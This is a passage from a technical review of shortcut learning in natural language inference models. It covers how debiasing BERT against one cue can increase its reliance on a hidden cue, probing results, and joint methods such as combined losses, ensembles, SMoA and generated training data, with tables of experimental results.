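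Each task then gets two added cues, independent of each other and of the real answer. The targeted cue is a single token. In lexical inference, for instance, "hate" becomes "like" in some entailments and "love" in some non-entailments. The hidden cue is a form of overlap that the bias-only model never uses. In lexical inference, each sentence begins with "What we think" or "What we believe", and the two openings match for entailment and differ for non-entailment. Some examples have neither cue.

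They trained BERT on each task normally and with three debiasing methods aimed at the targeted cue (reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization), and averaged the results over five random seeds. They measured reliance on a cue by how often the model's prediction matched the label the cue suggests. A value of 0.5 means the cue has no influence, and 1 means it determines every prediction.

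Ordinary BERT relied heavily on the targeted cue, with values from 0.847 to 0.986. Reweighting and product of experts brought all of these to between 0.47 and 0.51. Confidence regularization was less exact, leaving values from 0.418 to 0.683. By the usual standard of a targeted test, then, the methods mostly worked. Reliance on the hidden cue changed as follows:

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
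|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 |
| Sum numbers | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 |
| Factorization | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 |
| Lexical inference | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Logical inference | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 |
| Commonsense inference | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

In lexical inference under product of experts, reliance on the hidden cue rose from 0.750 to 1.000, so whether the openings matched decided every answer. Reweighting and product of experts consistently increased reliance on the hidden cue, as Ravichander and colleagues write of debiasing in general, but confidence regularization left it below the ordinary model's level in three of the six tasks (sum numbers, logical inference and commonsense inference). The drop in logical inference, from 0.637 to 0.627, is small enough to be noise, and Ravichander and colleagues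 don't report the spread across seeds.

Confidence regularization may behave differently because its main model learns from a teacher that already relies mostly on the targeted cue, which makes the main model less likely to replace that cue with another. On commonsense inference, it relied on the hidden cue less than before but still couldn't do the task.

Debiased models could produce these figures without having learned more about the hidden cue. In the two-cue illustration, on data where A and B were random, the ordinary model's answers would agree with B only half the time and the reweighted model's would agree every time, even though B's value as evidence never changed. A rise from 0.750 to 1.000 could likewise come from the loss of a competing cue, from extra learning, or from both. The cause makes little difference to someone using the model, since the answers follow the hidden cue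 either way.

Debiasing seldom improved performance on the task itself. On test examples with neither cue, accuracy fell in 12 of the 18 comparisons. The largest gain was 2.5 points, for lexical inference with product of experts, and the largest loss was 9 points, for greater number with confidence regularization.

### Why the difficulty of the task matters

In the illustration, the effect of removing shortcut A depends on how accurate the remaining evidence is. A model whose understanding is right 75% of the time relies on shortcut B, which is right 80% of the time. If its understanding were right 95% of the time, the model would rely on that instead and score 95% on examples where B gives the wrong answer. Removing a shortcut should therefore do the most harm when the real task is hard for the model.

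The six tasks fit this explanation reasonably well at the extremes. Ordinary BERT scored 94.5% on the greater number task without either cue, and the debiased versions relied only slightly more on the hidden cue. On factorization and commonsense inference, ordinary BERT scored about 50%, no better than guessing. After reweighting or product of experts removed the targeted cue on those two tasks, the hidden cue was the only thing left in the data that BERT could use.

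Ravichander and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the targeted cue in the data, to separate the effect of a second shortcut from the difficulty of the task. All three methods again reduced reliance on that cue, from at least 0.892 to between 0.458 and 0.590. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on examples without the cue.

| Task | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
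|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 86.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 79.6 |
| Sum numbers | 85.3 | 83.2 | 69.8 | 79.0 |
| Factorization | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| Lexical inference | 72.1 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Logical inference | 99.9 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Commonsense inference | 50.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 |

Debiasing worked on the greater-number task, where two of the three methods added more than 8 points. BERT was able to learn that task, but the shortcut had been holding it back. On the two hardest tasks, removing the only shortcut left the model close to guessing. The loss functions in these methods don't teach a model to factorize numbers or resolve pronouns, so a model without shortcuts can be expected to learn the real task only if it is capable of learning it.

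Debiasing also reduced performance on some learnable tasks. Product of experts lost more than 15 points on sum numbers, and reweighting lost about 10 points on logical inference, probably because both methods make less use of the examples that a model can solve with the cue.

Final accuracy alone can't measure difficulty, as logical inference shows. When the training data contained both cues and was reweighted against one, BERT scored 99.7% on examples with neither, so it had learned the task. But when the other, hidden cue was present, its answers agreed with that cue 90.4% of the time. It mostly relied on whether both sentences ended in the same added phrase, "once more" or "once again".

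One possible reason is that BERT learns the cue much faster than the logic. Ravichander and colleagues measured the difficulty of each task by its description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to a receiver whose model learns from them as they arrive. With two labels, guessing takes one bit per example, or 476 bits for the 476 examples they used in each language task. The results were 461 bits for lexical inference, 477 for logical and 480 for commonsense, so BERT had learned almost nothing about any of them at that sample size. It mastered logical inference with 20,000 training examples, but it needs far fewer to learn a repeated phrase.

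Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula for this kind of trade-off. They treat training as a search for the model p with the lowest total cost:

cost = L(p) + N · D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the model's imperfect predictions cost. A shortcut has a low L and a higher D, and the real task has a high L and a low D. The task therefore becomes the cheaper choice only when

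N > (L_task − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_task)

Experiments tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits, where the digit's color was a simple but unreliable guide to the label. As the amount of data grew, networks switched from one feature to another in the order the theory predicted.

The formula also applies when there are two shortcuts, A and B. Debiasing against A penalizes its use, but B is still simple to describe and still predicts the label fairly well. With a modest amount of data, the solution that minimizes the formula may then be to use B rather than learn the task. More data, a simpler task or a less accurate B would each make the model more likely to learn the task next.

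When Ravichander and colleagues added label noise to a lexical inference task, models trained with reweighting and product of experts relied increasingly on the hidden cue. Wrong labels make all evidence less accurate, but they are a bigger problem for a task that already takes many examples to learn. Deleting the examples that contained the targeted cue led to the greatest reliance, because it left the hidden cue without a competitor.

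A shortcut may also interfere with learning the task, beyond being an easier option. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves this for a small two-layer network. The label depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is true, so neither input helps predict it alone, but the data also contain a cue that does. The cue competes with the real pattern during training and eventually suppresses it, and it always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. NLI has a similar structure, because the label depends on how two sentences relate, while a giveaway word can help predict it alone. The result may not carry over to BERT, though, which is much larger and starts with substantial knowledge about language.

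If two shortcuts predict the label equally well, ease of learning may also determine which one the model comes to rely on. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites Hermann and Lampinen's earlier finding that image models tend to rely more on whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to decode from the network before training.

### How far the controlled results reach

The six tasks show that a model can switch to a hidden shortcut, but not how often this happens in MultiNLI. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their data are largely synthetic, with at most two planted cues, while real datasets may have many that interact. The task always determines the correct answer, and only the noise experiment includes wrong labels. They also studied only supervised training, not models that learn from a few examples in a prompt. *MiMu* (2025), a study of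 transformers trained on data with several shortcuts, also describes the effects of interactions between shortcuts as unknown.

The hidden cue in these tasks was also designed to be independent of the targeted one. This rules out the middle row of the earlier table, where removing A makes B less useful, so the experiment had little chance of finding positive transfer. Transfer could be better in natural data, or worse if the cues are associated in the other direction.

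To test whether the results were specific to BERT, the paper repeats the three language tasks with DeBERTa-large, a bigger and more recent model, and reports that it behaved in much the same way. The only evidence is a bar chart without exact figures, and its labels conflict. The caption says that the bars show reliance on the hidden overlap cue, but the panels are labelled with the targeted cue. The chart suggests that the problem isn't confined to BERT, but it is weak support for anything more specific.

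Reweighting and product of experts should ideally lead to the same classifier, because all six tasks have two labels. That classifier would use neither cue, because the task itself determines the label. On sum numbers, however, reliance on the hidden cue was 0.904 with reweighting and 0.627 with product of experts. The gap must come from how training proceeds on a limited number of examples. The ranking could easily be reversed on another dataset.

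### Shortcuts that remain inside the model

A model that has stopped following a shortcut may still detect it. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained BERT models with several debiasing methods, froze them, and took the vector from which each model makes its final prediction. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from that vector whether the pair fits the lexical overlap rule, whether it fits the subsequence rule, and whether the hypothesis has a negative word.

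The probe's score is its compression, which is the number of bits needed to send the answers by guessing divided by the number needed with the probe's help. A higher value means the information is easier to extract. The table gives averages over five seeds for models trained on MultiNLI, along with their accuracy on the matching non-entailment pairs in HANS.

| Model | Overlap, compression | Overlap, HANS | Subsequence, compression | Subsequence, HANS |
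|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Debiased (range) | 3.6 to 4.9 | 53.2% to 75.3% | 3.9 to 4.7 | 13.2% to 57.6% |

Every debiased model did better on HANS than the ordinary model, but the shortcut was also easier to extract from each of them. Changing only the strength of the debiasing had the same effect. Raising the power γ in the debiased focal loss from 1 to 4 increased compression for both overlap and subsequence.

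Two debiased models were exceptions on SNLI. They had lower compression than the ordinary model on both overlap questions, although they did better on HANS. Across models, compression and improvement on the challenge set correlated positively in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. The seventh correlation, for negation words on MultiNLI, was −0.26. Each correlation uses only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant at the 5% level on its own. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning and the experiment with γ are better evidence than the correlations.

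To learn that high overlap doesn't guarantee entailment, a model has to change how it treats high-overlap pairs, and being able to identify those pairs helps. He and colleagues had argued for changing the relation between a cue and the label instead of erasing the cue. These measurements suggest that reweighting and product of experts do something like this.

Mendelson and Belinkov also probed models trained on MultiNLI for nine ordinary linguistic properties, such as tense and whether the subject is singular or plural. Debiasing made little difference to most of them, so the increase for shortcuts wasn't just part of a general improvement in the vectors. They didn't test whether training against overlap makes negation cues easier to extract, or the reverse. That comparison would bear most directly on transfer between shortcuts.

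A model need not use the information it contains, which is the main objection to reading much into these results. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders on MultiNLI pairs that were all in the past tense, so tense couldn't help predict the label. A probe could still recover the tense of new sentences about 80% of the time, nearly as well as from encoders trained on mixed tenses. Much of that information came from the pretrained word vectors. In an artificial task, they inserted a letter into the inputs at random, and a probe could detect that too.

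Mendelson and Belinkov found signs of the same gap in their own results. In some models, negation words became easier to extract while accuracy on the hard pairs didn't improve. Higher compression therefore means that the cue is still available after training, not that the debiased model relies on it. Later fine-tuning on data where the cue works might make the model rely on it again, though none of these experiments tested this.

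A more direct way to test whether a model uses a cue is to edit the cue out and see if the prediction changes. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in MultiNLI and kept those that reliably occurred with a particular label. They then had a language model rewrite sentence pairs to remove the pattern without changing how the sentences relate. They counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the classifier's confidence in the associated label. BERT used nine of the ten patterns tested, but RoBERTa used six and ignored patterns associated with contradiction that BERT relied on.

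BERT and RoBERTa had learned from the same data, so a cue's accuracy in the training set doesn't by itself determine whether a model will start relying on it. In the illustration, the model switches to B only if it has already learned B or can learn it easily. Debiasing against overlap may therefore increase RoBERTa's reliance on contradiction words less than it would increase BERT's.

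## Removing several named shortcuts together

If a model that loses one shortcut falls back on the next, the obvious remedy is to suppress every known shortcut at once. The additive rule that Alavi derived also shows how many have to go. Where the genuine evidence points to the correct label, a model gets the answer right even with every remaining shortcut against it only if

s_c > Σ s_j over the shortcuts j that the model still uses

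In the illustration with two independent cues, removing A isn't enough, because B (1.39) is still stronger than understanding (1.10). If the model's understanding were right 90% of the time, its strength would be 2.20 and removing A would be enough. The policy that removes the fewest shortcuts is to start with the strongest and stop when the combined strength of the rest is less than that of the genuine evidence.

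Removing only some of the shortcuts can lower accuracy when the remaining ones are misleading. In another of Alavi's experiments, the cat and dog pictures carried eight added marks, each matching the label 95% of the time. Removing four of them lowered average accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on pictures where the only misleading marks were from the other four. Removing all eight raised accuracy on the worst group from zero to 68.6%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 99.9% to 72.6%, about the accuracy these networks can reach from the animals alone.

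Alavi could remove a mark completely by randomizing it, but randomizing word overlap in English sentences changes what they mean. Joint methods for NLI therefore have to combine imperfect measures of each shortcut.

### One bias-only model per shortcut

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained a separate bias-only model for each shortcut and extended both of their losses to use all of them. They decided against a single classifier with all the features, because it could learn relations between the shortcuts. With K bias-only models whose predictions are b¹ to b^K, joint product of experts is

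p̂ = softmax(log p + Σ_k log b^k), loss = −log p̂_y

The joint debiased focal loss averages the bias-only models' outputs, then weights each pair by the result:

b̄ = softmax((1/K) Σ_k log b^k), loss = −(1 − b̄_y)^γ log p_y

One formula adds the evidence from the bias-only models and the other averages it. If every bias-only model outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the average is also (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), however many models there are. Averaging works less well when only one shortcut applies. Suppose one bias-only model gives a pair's correct label a probability of 80%. With γ = 2, the pair gets a weight of 0.04. Averaging in a second model that gives each label a probability of one third raises the weight to 0.17, so the main model learns more from a pair that can be solved with a shortcut.

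The joint losses were tested on BERT, which was trained on MultiNLI to reduce reliance on the hypothesis-only and overlap shortcuts. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the hard subset comes from the mismatched development set.

| Training | MultiNLI | Hard subset | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Product of experts, hypothesis-only | 84.9 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| Product of experts, overlap | 84.6 | 77.9 | 66.3 |
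| Product of experts, both | 84.4 | 78.6 | 68.0 |
| Focal loss, hypothesis-only | 84.9 | 78.9 | 60.6 |
| Focal loss, overlap | 84.3 | 77.7 | 69.3 |
| Focal loss, both | 84.5 | 78.4 | 69.1 |

Both joint models improved on both tests and lost almost nothing on MultiNLI. They kept about 60% of the gain from hypothesis-only debiasing on the hard subset. On HANS, joint focal loss matched the overlap version, and joint product of experts beat it by 1.7 points. That lead may not be real, since the standard deviations over four runs were 1.2 and 0.6.

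This is the best evidence that changing only the loss can suppress two named shortcuts together, but the gains on the hard subset are small, at 1.1 and 0.8 points. The experiment also had little interference to overcome, because overlap debiasing alone didn't lower the hard-subset score here, although it did in the *Empirical Study*.

### Three combinations of three shortcuts

In the *Empirical Study*, Liu and colleagues tried to combine their bias-only models for overlap, hypothesis-only cues and length in three ways:

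- **Multiplied weights:** reweight each training pair by the product of its three weights, Π_k (1 − b^k_y).
- **Added log-probabilities:** use the same formula as joint product of experts, with three bias-only models.
- **Ensemble:** train three models, each reweighted against one shortcut, and combine their predictions at test time.

The table gives changes from ordinary BERT in percentage points.

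| Test | Baseline | Multiplied weights | Added log-probabilities | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SNLI | 72.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| *HypoNLI* | 73.9 | −2.2 | −3.5 | 0.0 |
| HANS | 63.8 | −9.2 | −2.3 | +8.7 |
| Lexically misleading | 65.4 | 0.0 | +3.5 | −0.5 |
| Lexical inference | 85.6 | +1.2 | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| Swap | 82.6 | −0.3 | −0.7 | +1.9 |
| Length | 82.2 | +0.4 | −2.3 | +0.9 |
| General datasets | 58.0 | −0.9 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
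| MultiNLI | 83.5 | +0.5 | −2.3 | +1.0 |

Multiplying the weights lowered the HANS score to 54.6%, and adding log-probabilities lowered it to 61.5%. The ensemble raised it to 72.5%, which was higher than the score of any of the six models debiased against a single shortcut.

Removing the shortcuts together lowered HANS scores more than the separate results would suggest. Reweighting separately against overlap, hypothesis-only cues and length changed the score by +5.4, +1.9 and −6.9 points. Those changes add up to +0.4, but multiplying the three weights lowered the score by 9.2 points. For product of experts, the separate changes add up to +2.9 points, but the combination lowered the score by 2.3, though that drop is within the spread between training runs.

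### Why the combined losses might fail

Multiplying the weights from several bias-only models makes the combined weights much more uneven. Suppose one bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on an easy pair and 0.1 on a hard one. The weights are 0.2 and 0.9, a ratio of 4.5. If three bias-only models give these same probabilities, the weights become 0.2³ = 0.008 and 0.9³ = 0.729, a ratio of about 91.

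A few pairs can then dominate training. Suppose each of three shortcuts is right on 80% of pairs, independently of the others. Pairs on which at most one shortcut is right make up 10.4% of the data, or about three pairs in a batch of 32, but get 54% of the total weight. Liu and colleagues divided each batch's loss by the sum of its weights, so these few pairs largely determine the direction of every update.

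A standard measure of how much data is left after weighting is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

In this example, reweighting against one shortcut leaves 100 pairs worth about 60 equally weighted ones. Reweighting against all three leaves them worth 21.

If the bias-only models respond to the same cue, both combinations also count that cue more than once. Suppose two of them output (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) because of one shared feature, and 80% of such pairs really are entailments. Adding log-probabilities gives products of 0.64, 0.01 and 0.01, which rescale to about (0.97, 0.015, 0.015). The combined prediction p̂ should assign entailment a probability of 80%, so the loss is lowest when the main model's own probability of entailment is about 6%, which means treating the cue as strong evidence against entailment. With a single bias-only model, that probability would be one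 third.

The same output of 0.97 would be correct if the two cues were independent given the label and the labels were equally common. Adding log-probabilities is therefore sound for shortcuts that are independent in this way, but the error grows as they share more evidence.

Multiplying the weights can also reverse a shortcut. If three bias-only models all rely on the same cue, and that cue is right 80% of the time, the 20% of pairs where it fails get 96% of the weight. A main model trained with those weights would learn that the cue nearly always points to the wrong label. The HANS total of 54.6% doesn't show whether this happened, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, whichever answer it gives.

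This is only a possible explanation. Liu and colleagues don't report how uneven their weights were or how often their bias-only models agreed. Some double counting is certain, because the length model uses the hypothesis length, which is also available to the hypothesis-only model. But three strong models that always agree are a worst case, and the weak length classifier probably added little to the imbalance.

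The formula can't be the whole problem either, since joint product of experts worked for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. They combined two shortcuts and left out length, and targeting length alone had lowered HANS scores for Liu and colleagues. Their hypothesis-only product of experts also improved scores on the test it targeted, while the corresponding model in the *Empirical Study* did not. They trained the bias-only models alongside the main one, with a small classifier for the hypothesis, whereas Liu and colleagues used the fixed predictions of a full RoBERTa model. Repeating the *Empirical Study* combinations without the length model would be the simplest way to narrow down the cause.

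### Ensembles of separately debiased models

The ensemble avoids both problems because each member trains against only one shortcut. Its HANS score of 72.5% is surprisingly high, though, given that its three members scored 69.2%, 65.7% and 56.9%. Their average of 63.9% is almost the same as ordinary BERT's score, so all of the gain over the baseline depends on how the members' predictions combine.

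An ensemble that averages probabilities can be right even when two of its three models are wrong, if the third is much more confident. Suppose that on a non-entailment pair the overlap-debiased model gives entailment 0.05, neutral 0.85 and contradiction 0.10, while the other two each give 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The averages are 0.35, 0.48 and 0.17, so the ensemble answers neutral, which is correct on HANS.

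Some of the gain may come from ensembling alone. Liu and colleagues didn't include an ensemble of three ordinary BERT models, which would have tested this. Their closest comparison uses RoBERTa-large trained on four NLI datasets without debiasing. A single model scored 79.6% on HANS, an ensemble of three scored 77.5%, and an ensemble of RoBERTa, BERT and XLNet (another pretrained network) scored 80.1%. Ensembling did little for those models, which makes it less likely to explain the 8.7-point gain here. But those models were much stronger than BERT-base and were trained on different data.

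The ensemble did no better or worse than the baseline on the hypothesis-only tests. Both scored 73.9% on *HypoNLI*, while the ensemble's hypothesis-debiased member scored 74.7% and its length-debiased member 75.2%.

Another ensemble lost much of its best member's advantage. *SMoA* includes a majority vote of three RoBERTa models, each trained on one kind of corrective data. The model trained on HANS pairs scored 87.3% on HANS and the other two about 75%. The vote scored 77.6%, because two models that agree on a wrong answer outvote the one that is right. It also scored 1.0 points below the ordinary model on hard SNLI and 1.8 points below it on the stress tests. The ensemble's results were therefore mixed, and it has to run three models on every input.

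### Treating the shortcuts as one

A single bias-only model trained on all the shortcut features avoids double counting, because it can learn how well they predict the label together. Karimi Mahabadi et al. decided against this design. He et al. had used it in 2019, with a large gain on HANS and losses on two of the stress tests.

Ravuru and Srivastava used a similar design with the surface patterns that their editing experiments had confirmed. For BERT, these were nine yes-or-no features, including several levels of word overlap, a negation in the hypothesis, and a hypothesis much longer than the premise. They trained a small bias-only model on these features and trained BERT against it with product of experts. In another version, they also weighted the training pairs to balance the labels among pairs with and without each pattern.

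BERT's HANS score rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, and to 65.0% with the extra weighting. RoBERTa's rose from 74.5% to 78.0%, and to 78.6% with the weighting. BERT's gains are less impressive than they look, because its ordinary model started about 9 points below the ordinary model of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, and the debiased versions finished only slightly above that model. The standard deviations over three runs were also more than 4 points. A different method aimed at negation alone reached 59.6%, so much of the improvement may not have depended on the overlap features.

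Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test on a hypothesis-only hard subset. BERT's accuracy on the full SNLI test set stayed at about 80% throughout, but a model can gain on the hard pairs and lose on the easy ones without changing its overall accuracy. The stable accuracy therefore isn't evidence about whether BERT's reliance on negation or other giveaway words changed.

Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger (2026), in *DISCO*, do without a bias-only model. They add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

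total loss = ordinary loss + λ · dependence(predictions, shortcuts | correct label)

The dependence term is a conditional distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and detects both linear and non-linear relations. It measures how strongly the model's predictions vary with the shortcut features among examples with the same correct label. A model that always predicted the right label would therefore incur no penalty, even though "not" is more common in contradictions. The measure treats all the features as one vector, so two features that carry the same information aren't counted twice. At test time the model needs only the sentences.

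Their one NLI experiment covers only negation. They trained TinyBERT, a small version of BERT, on MultiNLI and grouped the test pairs by label and negation. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 61.6% to 76.0%, about the same as with an established method that minimizes the loss of the worst group (75.5%). Their tests of several shortcuts together used pictures instead of text. In one, the network predicted which way a face was turned, with the height and direction of the light as misleading clues. Its accuracy, averaged over three poses, rose from 60.7% to 77.0% or 80.4%, depending on how they estimated the correlation. In another, the network predicted the size of simple shapes, with their horizontal and vertical positions as misleading clues. Penalizing both positions nearly eliminated their influence, while penalizing only one reduced the influence of both to a lesser extent.

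Kavak and colleagues point out that all such methods need every label to occur sometimes with every value of the shortcut. This gets harder to meet as more shortcuts are added. Three yes-or-no shortcuts and three labels make 24 groups, and only 261 pairs in the MultiNLI training set break the strict overlap rule. Dividing those by negation and length leaves very few pairs from which to learn what to do when several shortcuts mislead at once.

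### SMoA

Corrective training data can supply some of the missing pairs. *SMoA*, short for "sparse mixture of adapters", mixes the three corrective datasets that its ablations used separately (hypothesis-hard pairs, HANS pairs and pairs without giveaway words). The method is meant to let a model learn from all three without forgetting what it knew:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI in the ordinary way, then freeze all its weights.
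2. After each attention and feed-forward block, insert five small trainable networks called sub-adapters.
3. Add a gate at each of these points that scores the five sub-adapters for the current input and keeps the best two.
4. Train the sub-adapters and gates on the three corrective datasets together, adding up their losses.

If x is the output of the preceding block, a_i(x) the output of sub-adapter i, and W the gate's trainable weights, then

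g = softmax(top2(xW)), output = Σ_i g_i a_i(x)

where top2 sets every score except the two highest to minus infinity, so the other three sub-adapters get a weight of zero. Nobody assigns a sub-adapter to a shortcut. The gates have to learn a useful division of labor from the mixed data. Only 3.6% of the parameters change in training.

The table compares SMoA with simpler ways of learning from the same mixture. "All weights" means ordinary further training of the whole model, and "one adapter" means a single adapter at each point with no gate. In the last column, SMoA trained on MultiNLI and the corrective data at the same time instead of one after the other. Scores are in percent.

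| Test | Baseline | All weights | One adapter | SMoA | SMoA with MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SNLI | 75.9 | 75.2 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| *HypoNLI* | 79.5 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 84.4 | 81.7 |
| HANS | 71.5 | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.9 | 86.2 |
| Lexically misleading | 71.8 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 77.7 | 74.5 |
| Lexical inference | 89.3 | 86.1 | 90.6 | 89.8 | 89.2 |
| Swap | 85.0 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
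| Stress tests | 72.4 | 70.4 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 72.5 |
| Average of the seven | 77.9 | 80.2 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| Average without HANS | 79.0 | 79.2 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 79.9 |
| MultiNLI | 87.4 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 85.2 | 87.9 |

SMoA raised the seven-test average from 77.9% to 81.4%. Ordinary training on the same data mixture reached 80.2%, so about two thirds of the gain comes from the data rather than the architecture.

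Most of that shared gain is on HANS, where the training and test pairs use the same templates. Without HANS, training all the weights gained only 0.2 points on average, while a single adapter gained 1.2 and SMoA gained 1.5. Freezing the original model therefore seems to prevent some of the damage that corrective data does elsewhere, and choosing between sub-adapters adds little.

SMoA's lead over a single adapter is also fragile. It comes mostly from HANS and two small tests. The 3.2-point lead on the lexically misleading subset amounts to 21 pairs, and the 1.4-point lead on *HypoNLI* amounts to 5 pairs. Liu and colleagues do not report how much the results for these RoBERTa models vary between runs.

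SMoA stayed below the baseline on two tests, by 0.4 points on hard SNLI, which is within the usual variation, and by 2.3 on the stress tests. It also lost 2.3 points on MultiNLI. Including MultiNLI in the mixture removed nearly all these losses. That version matched or beat the baseline on every test except lexical inference, where it was 0.2 points lower, and it still scored 86.2% on HANS. Its average is lower than the first version's, but it is the better result if the model shouldn't exchange one weakness for another.

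Liu and colleagues also checked which sub-adapters the gates selected. The selections were almost the same for every test in the lower layers but differed in the last layer, where they correlated at 0.9 between the two hypothesis-only tests and at −0.23 between HANS and the negation stress test. Liu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that sub-adapters specialize in particular shortcuts. But the gates may instead be responding to the type of text, since both hypothesis-only tests consist of natural sentence pairs, HANS of short templated sentences, and the stress test of pairs with an odd phrase attached. Testing the gates on natural pairs with misleading word overlap would show whether they respond to the shortcut or to the template.

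SMoA takes fewer resources to train than the full model, but one forward pass took 2.7 times as long as in the original network, so at test time it is only slightly faster than an ensemble of three models. Handling a new shortcut also requires retraining all the sub-adapters.

### Generated and rewritten training pairs

*Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) describes a way to weaken many shortcuts in the training set. A language model generates new NLI pairs, and a filter discards those that would leave a listed surface feature too closely associated with one label. The main model then trains normally on the remaining pairs. On SNLI, one version of the filtered data raised accuracy on the hard subset by 2.5 points, and another raised accuracy on both the hard subset and the full test set.

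*SMoA* compares its own results with this method on BERT. The table shows changes from the baseline in percentage points.

| Test | Baseline | Generated data | SMoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard SNLI | 70.3 | +1.4 | +3.1 |
| *HypoNLI* | 73.7 | +4.1 | +6.1 |
| HANS | 53.5 | +13.4 | +34.9 |
| Lexically misleading | 64.8 | +6.3 | +5.0 |
| Lexical inference | 85.5 | +3.6 | −0.5 |
| Swap | 81.6 | +0.7 | +1.8 |
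| Stress tests | 69.2 | +0.1 | −2.3 |
| MultiNLI | 83.5 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

SMoA averages 2.7 points higher than the generated data over the seven challenge tests, entirely because of HANS. On the other six, the generated data averages 76.9% and SMoA 76.4%. The generated data also doesn't lower the score on any of the seven, although its gains on the swap and stress tests are negligible. Of the joint methods tested this broadly on BERT, the generated data has the most even results.

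Alavi had a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, rewrite existing MultiNLI pairs in 12 ways that should leave the label unchanged. The rewrites raised or lowered the overlap between premise and hypothesis, added or removed negation, lengthened or shortened the hypothesis, and changed names, style or word order, among other edits. A separate NLI model rejected rewrites that seemed to change the label. Alavi then trained BERT on all 12 kinds together. The table shows mean percentages over three runs. The last column is the share of predictions that changed when a test pair was rewritten without changing its label, so lower is better.

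| Training | MultiNLI | HANS | HANS, non-entailment | Changed by rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| All 12 rewrites | 84.5 | 64.7 | 31.7 | 8.8 |
| Product of experts, overlap only | 83.3 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 11.8 |

Training on the rewrites made BERT more robust to many kinds of edits without lowering its accuracy on MultiNLI. It helped much less on HANS than product of experts aimed at overlap did, probably because the language model rarely produced the kind of pairs that HANS tests. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailments in which every hypothesis word came from the premise. Asking the model for more overlap isn't enough to produce many such pairs.

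Product of experts had the opposite profile. It nearly tripled accuracy on the HANS non-entailments while making predictions slightly more sensitive to harmless rewriting.

Alavi also added the kinds of rewrite one at a time. The first kind, longer hypotheses, lowered the HANS score from 59.0% to 56.6%, but the score reached 62.3% with six kinds. Alavi attributes the initial drop to removing one shortcut while others remained. Training time may also have affected the scores, because each addition meant more training. A related version of the method scored 57.2% after 4,000 training steps and 62.4% after 12,000. Training on all 12 kinds for only 4,000 steps gave 59.4%, barely above the 59.0% without rewrites.

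## Debiasing without naming the shortcuts

All of the joint methods above start from a list of shortcuts or corrective edits, so a cue that nobody listed can stay in the model. An alternative is to replace the bias-only model built on hand-picked features with a weak learner, a model that sees whole sentence pairs but has too little data or too few parameters to learn much beyond easy patterns. The main model is then trained to rely less on whatever the weak learner picked up. If shortcuts are easier to learn than the task, this should suppress several at once, including some that nobody has noticed.

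### Ways to make a learner weak

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) uses a weak learner with the same design as the main model, BERT-base, but trains it on only 2,000 MultiNLI pairs for three epochs. The weak learner then predicts labels for the rest of the training set, and its probabilities replace b in reweighting, product of experts or confidence regularization.

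They got the idea from an experiment with a planted cue. They added a number representing a label to 30% of the MultiNLI hypotheses, and the number matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of those. Early in training, BERT scored 100% on test pairs where the number matched the correct label and almost 0% where it didn't, so it had learned to follow the number before it learned much else.

An early checkpoint from an ordinary run makes a poor weak learner, though, because it gives most of its answers a probability of only about 0.4. Training for several passes over a small sample produces a much more confident model. Utama and colleagues chose the sample size and the number of epochs so that the weak learner would get 60% to 70% of the training pairs it had not seen right and give more than 90% of its answers a probability above 0.9. They can check both conditions on the training set, without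 a challenge set.

Sanh and colleagues instead limit the size of the network, using a small pretrained model as the weak learner in a product of experts. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* trains a low-capacity model alongside the main one. An extension of that method handles shallow patterns that can rule out a wrong label without identifying the right one.

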